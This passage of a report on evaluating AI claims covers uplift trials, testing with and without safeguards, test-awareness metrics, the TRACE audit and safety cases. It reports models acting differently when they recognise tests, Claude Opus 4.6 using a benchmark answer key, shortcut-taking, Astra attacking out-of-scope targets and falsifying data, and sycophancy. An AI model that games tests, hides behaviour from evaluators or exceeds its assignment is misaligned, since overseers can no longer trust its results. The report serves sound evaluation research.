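Other users have had different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% of the time for students without one. But a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, which *Exploring patient trust* also describes, found that using a model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Factors other than expertise clearly affect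 the results, and a company can't use a trial on medical students to support a claim about patients.

A model-only test can also make a product look worse than it is. One evaluation found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that the evaluation made the model answer with a single letter and stopped it from using outside information. The paper found that such choices affect the measured failure rate. The format of a test is therefore a scaffold too, and it usually differs from the one customers use.

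### Trials of dangerous skills

To assess whether a model could help someone do harm, evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Some of the best evidence comes from biology. In a post on the lessons of a summer 2025 laboratory trial, METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

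In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

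These results do not show that the models gave no help. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

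For novices working alone under these conditions, models from mid-2025 probably didn't increase success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Four in ten people in the group with models never uploaded an image to them, and a more practised user might get much more out of the models. METR adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

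On computer-based tasks, models helped novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The table shows some of these results beside those of the medical study.

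| Task | Models alone | People using models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a medical condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% (average model) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1% (best model) | 27.8% |

The novices did better than the best model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended problems. But a few participants found the full text of some questions online, which may have raised the novices' score. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the novices had several models, the internet and plenty of time, while each model answered from a single prompt.

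The results of an uplift trial can also differ from expert ratings of a model's output. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had 527 novices write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan.

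The experts rated the model's instructions expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Reporting only the instruction ratings would have made the two areas look equally worrying. The experts rated plans on paper, though, and nobody knows how well their estimates would match real attempts.

New models come out faster than trials with people can be completed. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised medical trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model. Between trials, a company would have to argue that its new model resembles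 the ones in the last trial. The proposal also relies on the company being able to tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

### When a test result sets an upper limit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level but provides "only an upper bound" for claims at any higher level. The medical study fits this rule, because people using the models did far worse than the models alone.

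Their own experiment does not fit the rule. Claude scored 0.42 on verification as a plain chatbot, which they describe as the response-level baseline. A scaffold raised the score to 2.00, which would be impossible if the baseline were an upper limit. The result for Humanity's Last Exam also goes against the rule, although the leaked questions make it weaker evidence. The rule is wrong about scores, but it makes more sense as advice to authors not to claim more than their evidence shows.

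The difference matters most for claims that an AI can't do something, because a developer who believed the rule might see a bare model's low score on hacking exercises and assume that no product built on that model could do better.

A test result can still support a bound claim if the test is at least as demanding as real use. The coding company could run test T with every permission a customer might grant and no step asking users to confirm deletions. If real customers give the agent the same or narrower permissions, and the confirmation step can only prevent damage, the rate in the test should be at least as high as in similar customer tasks. The company would have to check both assumptions. The second could fail if the model proposes riskier commands when it is told that a human will review them, and the human approves them without looking.

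### Tests with and without safeguards

Developers switch off safeguards for tests more often than any other part of a system, and the results support different claims depending on whether the safeguards were on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model could contribute to harm if someone got round them or stole the model's weights, while tests with safeguards show whether they work against the attacks that the testers tried.

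The researchers illustrate this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the questions were rewritten as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. They describe the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

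| Result | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails without safeguards, despite thorough elicitation | It lacks the ability, so the safeguards matter less | Whether better tools or users would bring the ability out |
| The model succeeds without safeguards | The harm is possible if the safeguards fail | How often they fail |
| The system refuses or blocks the request with safeguards on | The safeguards stop the kinds of attack in the test | What other attackers could do, and whether the model has the ability |

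Amazon's study found radiological uplift in a model that didn't yet have its final safeguards. The company then trained the model further, updated its content moderation and repeated the test, and the new version stayed below the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues say that their main results informed those changes and don't describe the deployed model. A safety report would overstate the product's risk if it presented the original result as that risk, but quoting only the retest would hide how much the lower result depends on the new safeguards.

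The laboratory trial also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so its result is weak evidence of how well a protected product would stop a novice. In the computer-based study, which used models with safeguards, 89.6% of the participants with model access indicated no difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from participants' written accounts, not a count of blocked requests, but it is a reason not to assume that safeguards work just because they are present.

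A single release can require several claims. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a model but have different safeguards, so a claim about how much hacking help the public can get needs evidence from Fable with its safeguards on. If Fable's extra safeguards only block requests, tests of Mythos might set an upper limit on that help, but they can't measure how well those safeguards work.

Safety results also depend on the system prompt. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API (the connection other companies use to build products on the model) without a system prompt. The company reported a similar benefit in its September card. A low rate of harmful answers on claude.ai is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low in a product with a different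 system prompt or none.

The coding company should run test T both with and without the confirmation step and file permissions. The run without them would show how often the agent attempts something destructive, which is the relevant rate for a customer who disables the protections. The run with them, and with programmers making the decisions, would show how often data is actually lost, which is much closer to what the 0.1% claim is about. Both results apply to customers' work only if the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

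## Adjusting a claim when a model behaves differently under test

Anthropic runs a test much like test T, in which Claude writes code and has opportunities to do damage, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but Anthropic found signs of that suspicion in the model's internal states 16% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a rate of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on them.

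Anthropic trained one copy of the model to describe the internal states in words and another copy to reconstruct them from the description. A description is good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. Some descriptions are still wrong and mention details that appear nowhere in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. These mistakes would presumably occur in real conversations too, so they probably don't explain the whole difference between 16% and under 1%.

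### How often models recognise tests

Some other reports contain higher rates, though they don't all count the same thing.

| Model | What counted as recognition | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (May 2026) | Internal signs of suspicion | 16% and 26% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning that mentions a test | 41.1% and 50.6% | – |
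| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that appear to affect a choice | 43% | – |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found stated recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5's rate at high effort was 27.7%. The Mythos 5.2 figure is from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 35% on the same measure.

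The measures differ, so the table is not a ranking. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluators measured.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use much more often than they mention it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions seemed to account for most of its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of any of six models to partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

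It is only mildly reassuring if a model rarely says it is being tested, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. The report compares how often the model says this in the developer's safety tests and in real traffic, and finds the rates similar except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards).

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

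A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found small effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between observed and unobserved settings. Knecht and colleagues found that when models said they recognised a test, this had a limited effect on their behaviour.

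OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, then changed how much the models reasoned about being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less common when they introduced it. So at least part of the apparent improvement from training depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

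The effect can also change abruptly from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the result covers only one task and one wording of the added line.

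Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute faced this possibility when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be a simulation. The test exaggerates the danger if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, but the institute hadn't yet established whether this was the case.

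A recognition rate alone therefore shows neither the size nor the direction of the error in a test result. In the Mythos 5.2 card, cheema finds it unclear how common recognition is and complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour. Apollo weakened its conclusion because of the same uncertainty. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo holds that such low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given the high rate of recognition and the three-day testing period.

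### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the change in behaviour directly. They define the Evaluation Differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is its rate under deployment-like conditions, for the same tasks and the same version of the model. The scoring rule must also be the same in both. Each behaviour has its own ED. For the coding agent's destructive actions, a negative value means that the agent does more damage in deployment-like conditions than in the test.

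This definition does not depend on what the model knows. The UK AI Security Institute found that a measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. A developer that tested only questions would have to restrict its claim in the same way, even though the model had not recognised that it was being tested.

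To compare behaviours scored on different scales, Vishwarupe and colleagues also give a normalised form:

$$nED = \frac{P_T - P_D}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2}{2}}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two conditions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. This version can make a rare harm look trivial. If an agent does damage in none of the test-like runs and 0.4% of the deployment-like runs, its nED is about −0.09. Even an effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, yet a damage rate of 0.4% is four times the coding company's limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both forms and treat the plain difference as the main one for safety.

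They also prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal the ED. For example, evaluators might run two models equally often in each condition. Model A does damage in every test-like run and in no deployment-like run, so its average is 1/2 and its ED is 1. Model B does damage in half the runs in each condition, so its average is also 1/2 but its ED is 0. A less extreme pair would be an agent that does damage in 0% of runs in one condition and 0.4% in the other, and an agent that does damage in 0.2% of runs in both.

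Evaluators who have run both conditions can solve this by publishing the two rates separately. More often, they never sampled deployment-like conditions. The average of an ordinary benchmark measures only $P_T$, and more runs make that measurement more precise without providing any information about $P_D$.

### What happens to each form of claim

The effect of a given ED depends on the form of the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four outcomes.

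| Outcome | Form of claim it usually affects | When it applies | What the author can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Existence or bound | ED is zero or has the sign the claim needs | The original claim, with the observed conditions stated |
| Degraded | Prevalence | ED is more than trivial, and moderate or of unknown sign | A range or a one-sided limit instead of a single rate |
| Inverted | Threshold | ED puts the deployment rate on the wrong side of the threshold | A result for the test conditions only |
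| Undetermined | Any | Nobody can estimate ED well enough | A weaker claim, with a note of what evidence would settle it |

If the coding agent wiped a database once during a test, the claim that it can do so is still true however much its behavior differs between testing and deployment. With such a difference, a claim that it does damage in about 0.05% of customers' tasks would need a wider range or a statement that the true figure is probably higher.

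For a claim that the deployment rate is at most $\tau$, inversion occurs when

$$ED < P_T - \tau$$

Substituting $P_T - P_D$ for ED turns this into $P_D > \tau$, so the test result cancels out. A company that has measured $P_D$ directly can compare it with its limit without using the ED. The ED is more useful when the company has to infer $P_D$, for instance from the difference it measured for an earlier version, or when it wants to know how much its test results differ from behavior in deployment.

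The same formula covers bound claims. The claim that customers will see a rate no higher than the rate on test T sets $\tau$ equal to $P_T$, so any negative ED inverts it. Readers can therefore rely on the table's "stable" label for bound claims only after checking the sign of ED.

Comparisons between models aren't among the four forms, but the algebra extends to them. For models A and B,

$$P_{D,A} - P_{D,B} = (P_{T,A} - P_{T,B}) - (ED_A - ED_B)$$

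The difference between two models' test scores carries over fully to deployment only if both models have the same ED, which is doubtful when one recognises tests much more often than the other.

Vishwarupe and colleagues think deception and hidden abilities are the most exposed to inversion, because a model that recognises a test has the most incentive to suppress them.

### Auditing the coding agent's claim

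Suppose the coding agent has completed 3,000 tasks on test T without a destructive action. That is enough to support the 0.1% limit if the tasks are independent and the test resembles customers' work. TRACE is a procedure for checking whether the test resembles customers' work.

The auditor first scopes the claim by filling in the claim specification record. The company did this while drafting. It matters here that the company wrote down the 0.1% limit before anyone saw the replay.

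The next step is to build and validate the two sets of conditions. The test-like set is test T. For the deployment-like set, the company could restore copies of real projects, with customers' consent, and give the agent the instructions and permissions those customers gave it. Independent raters then try to sort unlabeled samples from the two sets. If they succeed, the auditor lists the features that distinguish the sets. If they fail, the sets may still differ in ways that a model can detect and people can't.

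This sorting exercise shows whether the sets differ, but not whether the deployment-like set resembles deployment, so raters should also try to distinguish the rebuilt tasks from records of real ones. Because customers vary, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend building several deployment-like sets and checking that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

The auditor then gathers whatever evidence is available about how the agent responds to the two settings:

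- differences in its behaviour
- statements that it may be in a test
- internal signs of recognition
- features of a task that change its behaviour when the auditor removes them.

Only the internal signs normally require the developer's cooperation. Vishwarupe and colleagues prioritise behaviour because the claim is about behaviour and outsiders can measure it.

The central step is the replay. The auditor runs tasks under deployment-like conditions with the same version of the agent and scores them by the same rule. Suppose the agent does damage in 8 of 2,000 tasks, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.17% to 0.79%. Then

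$$ED = 0\% - 0.4\% = -0.4 \text{ points}, \qquad P_T - \tau = 0\% - 0.1\% = -0.1 \text{ points}$$

Since −0.4 is less than −0.1, the claim is inverted. The agent exceeds the 0.1% limit under deployment-like conditions, although it appeared to meet the limit in the test. At 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 400 destructive actions, compared with a limit of 100.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the conditions had no effect, the probability that all eight incidents would fall among the 2,000 replayed tasks rather than the 3,000 test tasks is about $0.4^8$, or 1 in 1,500. The lower end of the interval is also above the limit. It would still be above the limit, at about 0.11%, if the 2,000 tasks were similar enough to count as only 1,000 independent ones.

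The auditor also removes the distinguishing features one at a time to see which affect the result. This takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. An agent that does damage in 0.4% of tasks needs about 750 runs to have a 95% chance of doing it at least once, so checking ten features would take about 7,500 runs. The company can withdraw its claim without this information, but needs it to fix test T. It might find that the agent had recognised the test, or merely that customers' projects were messier than the test's.

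Finally, the auditor restricts the claim and prints the new version beside the original, with the reason for the change. For the coding agent it could read:

> Version 2.1 took no destructive actions without permission in 3,000 tasks on test T. In 2,000 tasks rebuilt from customers' work, it took such actions in 0.4% (95% interval 0.17% to 0.79%). The evidence does not support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% in customers' use.

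The replay could support a looser limit of roughly 0.75% for this kind of work, but the company would then be choosing its threshold after seeing the result and would have to disclose that.

### Three published cases

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to three cases from published reports. The cases illustrate how to classify claims, but they include no new audit or measurement of any model.

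In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, found its answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues keep the claim that the model achieved its score under the observed conditions, but weaken any claim about how well it would do research for users. Even the first claim needs careful wording, because a correct answer on the affected questions shows that the model could find the key.

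The second case is Anthropic's work on internal states. Nobody had measured behaviour in matching deployment-like conditions, so Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim about coding ability on SWE-bench Verified as undetermined. They call the claim about destructive coding a "candidate" for inversion and suspend it until somebody runs a replay. But both claims have the same gap in their evidence, and by the paper's own definitions "undetermined" would also fit the destructive-coding claim. The stronger label makes sense as a warning to check that claim first.

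Experiments in the anti-scheming work by OpenAI and Apollo show that reasoning about tests lowered the measured rate of covert behaviour, so the rate could be higher in deployment. But the experiments suppressed that reasoning in tests rather than observing the model in deployment, and the published report gave no threshold that the rate had to stay below. The restricted claim is that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, at least partly because the models recognised the tests.

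Vishwarupe and colleagues say the most urgent next step is a real audit, carried out with a developer, in which others can dispute the choice of deployment-like conditions.

### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI's forecasting method has a new model continue real conversations that users had with an older one, which already provides something close to the deployment-like half of such an audit. Williams and colleagues compared simulated and real traffic for GPT-5.2 on three measures of test recognition and found rates within a factor of 2.6 of each other. But in alignment tests, the model said it was being tested at least 67 times as often as in real traffic.

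The method is fairly good at predicting which misbehaviours will become more or less common. Among those whose real rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the categories both covered, the method was right in 92% of cases and the usual tests in 54%.

The size of a rate is harder to predict, as the 21-fold error for calculator hacking showed. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using conversations from an older model's users was therefore a smaller problem than the differences between the simulated and real environments.

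If the coding company's replay had an error of this size and overstated the true rate by a factor of 2.5, the estimate would fall from 0.4% to 0.16%, still above the 0.1% limit. But the bottom of the interval would fall to 0.07%, so an auditor who doubted the replay that much could call the claim unresolved instead of refuted. Either way, the company would have no grounds for promising 0.1%.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools change files and contact other services, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and asked a judge model to pick the real session from each pair. When the simulator had no extra resources, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.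 This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

OpenAI used a similar simulation to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The full system card gives the rates as well as the ratio. In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Serious misbehaviour includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking, so the category overlaps with what the coding company wants to measure.

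However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising the simulation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but this check can't rule out recognition that the models didn't state.

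OpenAI relies more on its realism check, in which a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judge was Sol, so the check shows how well Sol can detect the simulation, and Astra may be better at it.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, and they correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. Nobody has shown that public conversations would work as well for agents.

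### Who decides what counts as deployment

The verdict on a claim can depend on which test conditions are counted as deployment-like. Suppose six of the coding agent's eight incidents happened in 300 tasks that involved live databases. If the company excludes those tasks as atypical, two incidents in 1,700 tasks remain. The rate falls to 0.12%, with an interval from about 0.01% to 0.42%, and the claim goes from refuted to unresolved even though the agent hasn't changed.

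Developers have a good case for defining the conditions themselves, because they hold the records of how people use their products and privacy limits how widely they can share those records. OpenAI's forecasts excluded business customers, traffic from products that other companies build on its models, and conversations with attached files, partly for technical reasons that an outsider might not have foreseen. But even a well-informed developer can define deployment too narrowly, and because of these exclusions, the forecasts best describe the remaining users.

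Vishwarupe and colleagues object to leaving the decision to the developer alone. Evaluation becomes "safety theatre", they argue, if the developer can see behaviour in both conditions while a regulator sees only the test results. They want developers to publish the conditions in a form others can challenge, disclose what share of the original test they replayed, and involve independent auditors or the institutions that will use the system. They would withhold some details, because a developer that knows exactly which conditions an auditor will use can train its model to behave well in them.

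These proposals leave open who has the final say when the parties disagree, which Vishwarupe and colleagues regard as a matter of institutional design and political will. The coding company could let an auditor draw the sample from its logs under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then report results for live databases separately from those for other work, so customers could find the figure that applies to them.

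Sometimes nobody can build a defensible set. The auditor may lack access, money or tools, a problem that more resources would solve. In other cases the task exists only as a test, as with competition problems and attack scenarios that evaluators invent, so there is no ordinary use to imitate. In both cases, TRACE classifies the claim as undetermined and requires the report to include the reason.

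A company launching its first coding agent has no customers' sessions to replay. It could offer the agent to a small group whose files it backs up continuously, and make no claim about how often the agent misbehaves until it has enough of their logs. Meanwhile, it could rely on protections that don't depend on the agent's good behaviour. For example, the operating system can block access to a customer's live database whether or not the agent recognises a test.

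## Combining separate claims into a case for release

Suppose the coding company's evidence supports three claims: the agent did no damage in 3,000 tasks on test T; it never got out of the project folder, even with hints; and customers' backups run every night. Even if all three are true, the manager who has to approve the release still can't tell whether to do so, because nobody has worked out how much damage customers would suffer in that case or what the claims leave out.

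A long list of claims can also hide a gap. Of the 74 claims that Khuu and colleagues collected from the GPT-5 system card, 29 concern chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerns fairness. Those counts may reflect the right priorities, but the card doesn't explain how much support each requirement needed. For a release decision, someone has to state what the claims should establish together and why they are enough to establish it.

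### What a safety case contains

Safety engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise flats have since adopted them.

A safety case starts with a top claim about a system in a stated use. Below it are subclaims that should together establish the top claim, each supported by its own evidence. The case also lists assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving them, and defeaters, which are facts or conditions that would make the argument fail. A defeater can contradict a claim or undermine the evidence for it. For example, if the agent recognised test T, its clean record there is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even if it is just as careful in real work.

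Authors sometimes leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

The coding company's top claim could be "Version 2.1 is safe enough for professional programmers to use on their own projects." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so the company has to say which risks it would not accept. It has already set a limit of 0.1% of tasks for destructive actions. Before the replay, its case might have looked like this:

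| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the agent takes a destructive action without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks | 3,000 clean tasks on test T | Test T resembles customers' work | The agent does more damage outside the test |
| Permission checks: the agent can't touch anything the customer hasn't opened to it | Inspection of the operating system's permissions, and failed attempts to break out | Customers open only what a task needs | Customers routinely connect live databases |
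| Recovery: customers can get most lost data back from last night's backup | Practice restores | The agent can't reach the backups | The agent deletes a backup while freeing up disk space |
| Monitoring: the company notices within a day if losses exceed the limit, and can withdraw the version | Planted incidents and a practice withdrawal | Losses show up in the logs | Customers discover a loss months later |

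### Repairing the case after the replay

The agent did damage in 0.4% of tasks in the replay, which refutes the behaviour subclaim. This result doesn't directly affect the permission checks, which work or fail regardless of how the agent behaves. But the company designed recovery and monitoring for about a quarter as many incidents as the replay implies. The top claim no longer follows, because none of the other subclaims shows that the rate stays below 0.1%.

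The company could loosen the limit, but it would then accept a risk it had earlier judged too high. A better option is to change the product so that it takes a snapshot of the project before each task and automatically restores whatever the agent destroys. The company counts an action as destructive only if the user cannot restore the data automatically, so snapshots that work would lower the rate of destructive actions.

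Two new subclaims could then replace the failed one. The first is that the agent destroys data, before any restoring, in at most 0.75% of tasks, which the replay supports. The second is that the snapshots restore at least 87% of those losses. Together they would bring the rate down to

$$0.75\% \times (1 - 0.87) \approx 0.1\%$$

The second subclaim seems to need few tests. By the zero-failure formula, 22 successful restores in 22 attempts are enough, provided the attempts cover a representative sample of the damage the agent does.

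### Three types of argument

The repair also changes the type of argument. The old subclaim relied on trusting the agent not to destroy data, while the new ones rely on a safeguard. The company can't argue that the agent is unable to destroy data, because customers pay for an agent that can delete files.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What often defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | Failure on tasks easier than the harm, after thorough elicitation and with a margin for later improvements | Better tools or prompts |
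| Safeguards prevent the harm | Skilled attackers' failure to get past them, and a check that they cover every route to the harm | A new jailbreak, an unguarded route or stolen weights |
| The model can be trusted not to cause the harm | Good behaviour in deployment-like conditions, and reasons to think it doesn't depend on recognising tests | Different behaviour when the model thinks nobody is testing it |

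A safety case can use all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July, covers the risk that a misaligned AI system carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. While that risk is only plausible, Anthropic expects the argument to rely heavily on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the system has no propensity to deceive or sabotage.

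In 2025, developers began to rely more on safeguards because the inability argument was getting harder to make. Anthropic, for example, stopped using a biology benchmark to rule out danger. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A developer in that position has to show that its protections work. In December, a short Bloomberg news item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, and that it would rely on a "layered safety stack". A company that plans this way can apply the protections without first determining whether a model has reached the threshold.

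It is harder to show that a model can be trusted. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to a Japanese news report on its new safety measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore relies mainly on containment and monitoring while it trains a model. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. The company tests alignment first, but the change still replaces a barrier that engineers can inspect with a judgement about how the model will behave.

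### When sound inferences don't combine

Suppose the coding company runs 60 practice restores and all of them succeed, which supports a success rate of at least 95%, or a failure rate of at most 5%. Multiplying the 0.75% damage rate by that 5% gives about 0.04%, well below the limit.

In the practice restores, however, a script had deleted ordinary project files. If six of the eight incidents in the replay happened in live databases, which the snapshots don't cover, those six alone amount to 0.3% of the 2,000 tasks, three times the limit. The company can't multiply the results of the replay and the practice restores, even if both are sound.

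Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives this problem a general form:

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Reynolds calls an inference projectible if there are good grounds for extending it from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. Two inferences can each be projectible without the chain that combines them being projectible. Before combining them, an assessor should check that the conclusion of the first matches the premise of the second in object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

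| | Replay | Practice restores | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 2.1 with customers' permissions | The snapshot tool, with a script doing the damage | Only if the agent leaves the snapshots alone |
| Population | Everything the agent destroyed, mostly in live databases | Project files | No |
| Conditions | The agent keeps working after the damage | Restoring starts at once | Unknown |
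| Outcome | Data destroyed | Data fully restored | Yes, if both count the same data |
| Period | Customers' past sessions | The month before release | Probably |

Where two entries differ, the company needs separate evidence to connect them. Even if all five match, the two inferences may rely on incompatible assumptions. They may also rely on the same data, in which case they give less support than two independent studies would.

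Vendors of legal research software, for example, advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Retrieving documents was a reason to expect fewer errors, but it didn't show that there would be none.

Kane's argument-based validation already requires testers to justify every step, and Reynolds agrees that it has room for these checks. Kane also wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that someone must first establish that the links connect. This is easy to overlook in AI safety, where a developer may test the model, another company may build the product, and only the customer may know what the backups cover.

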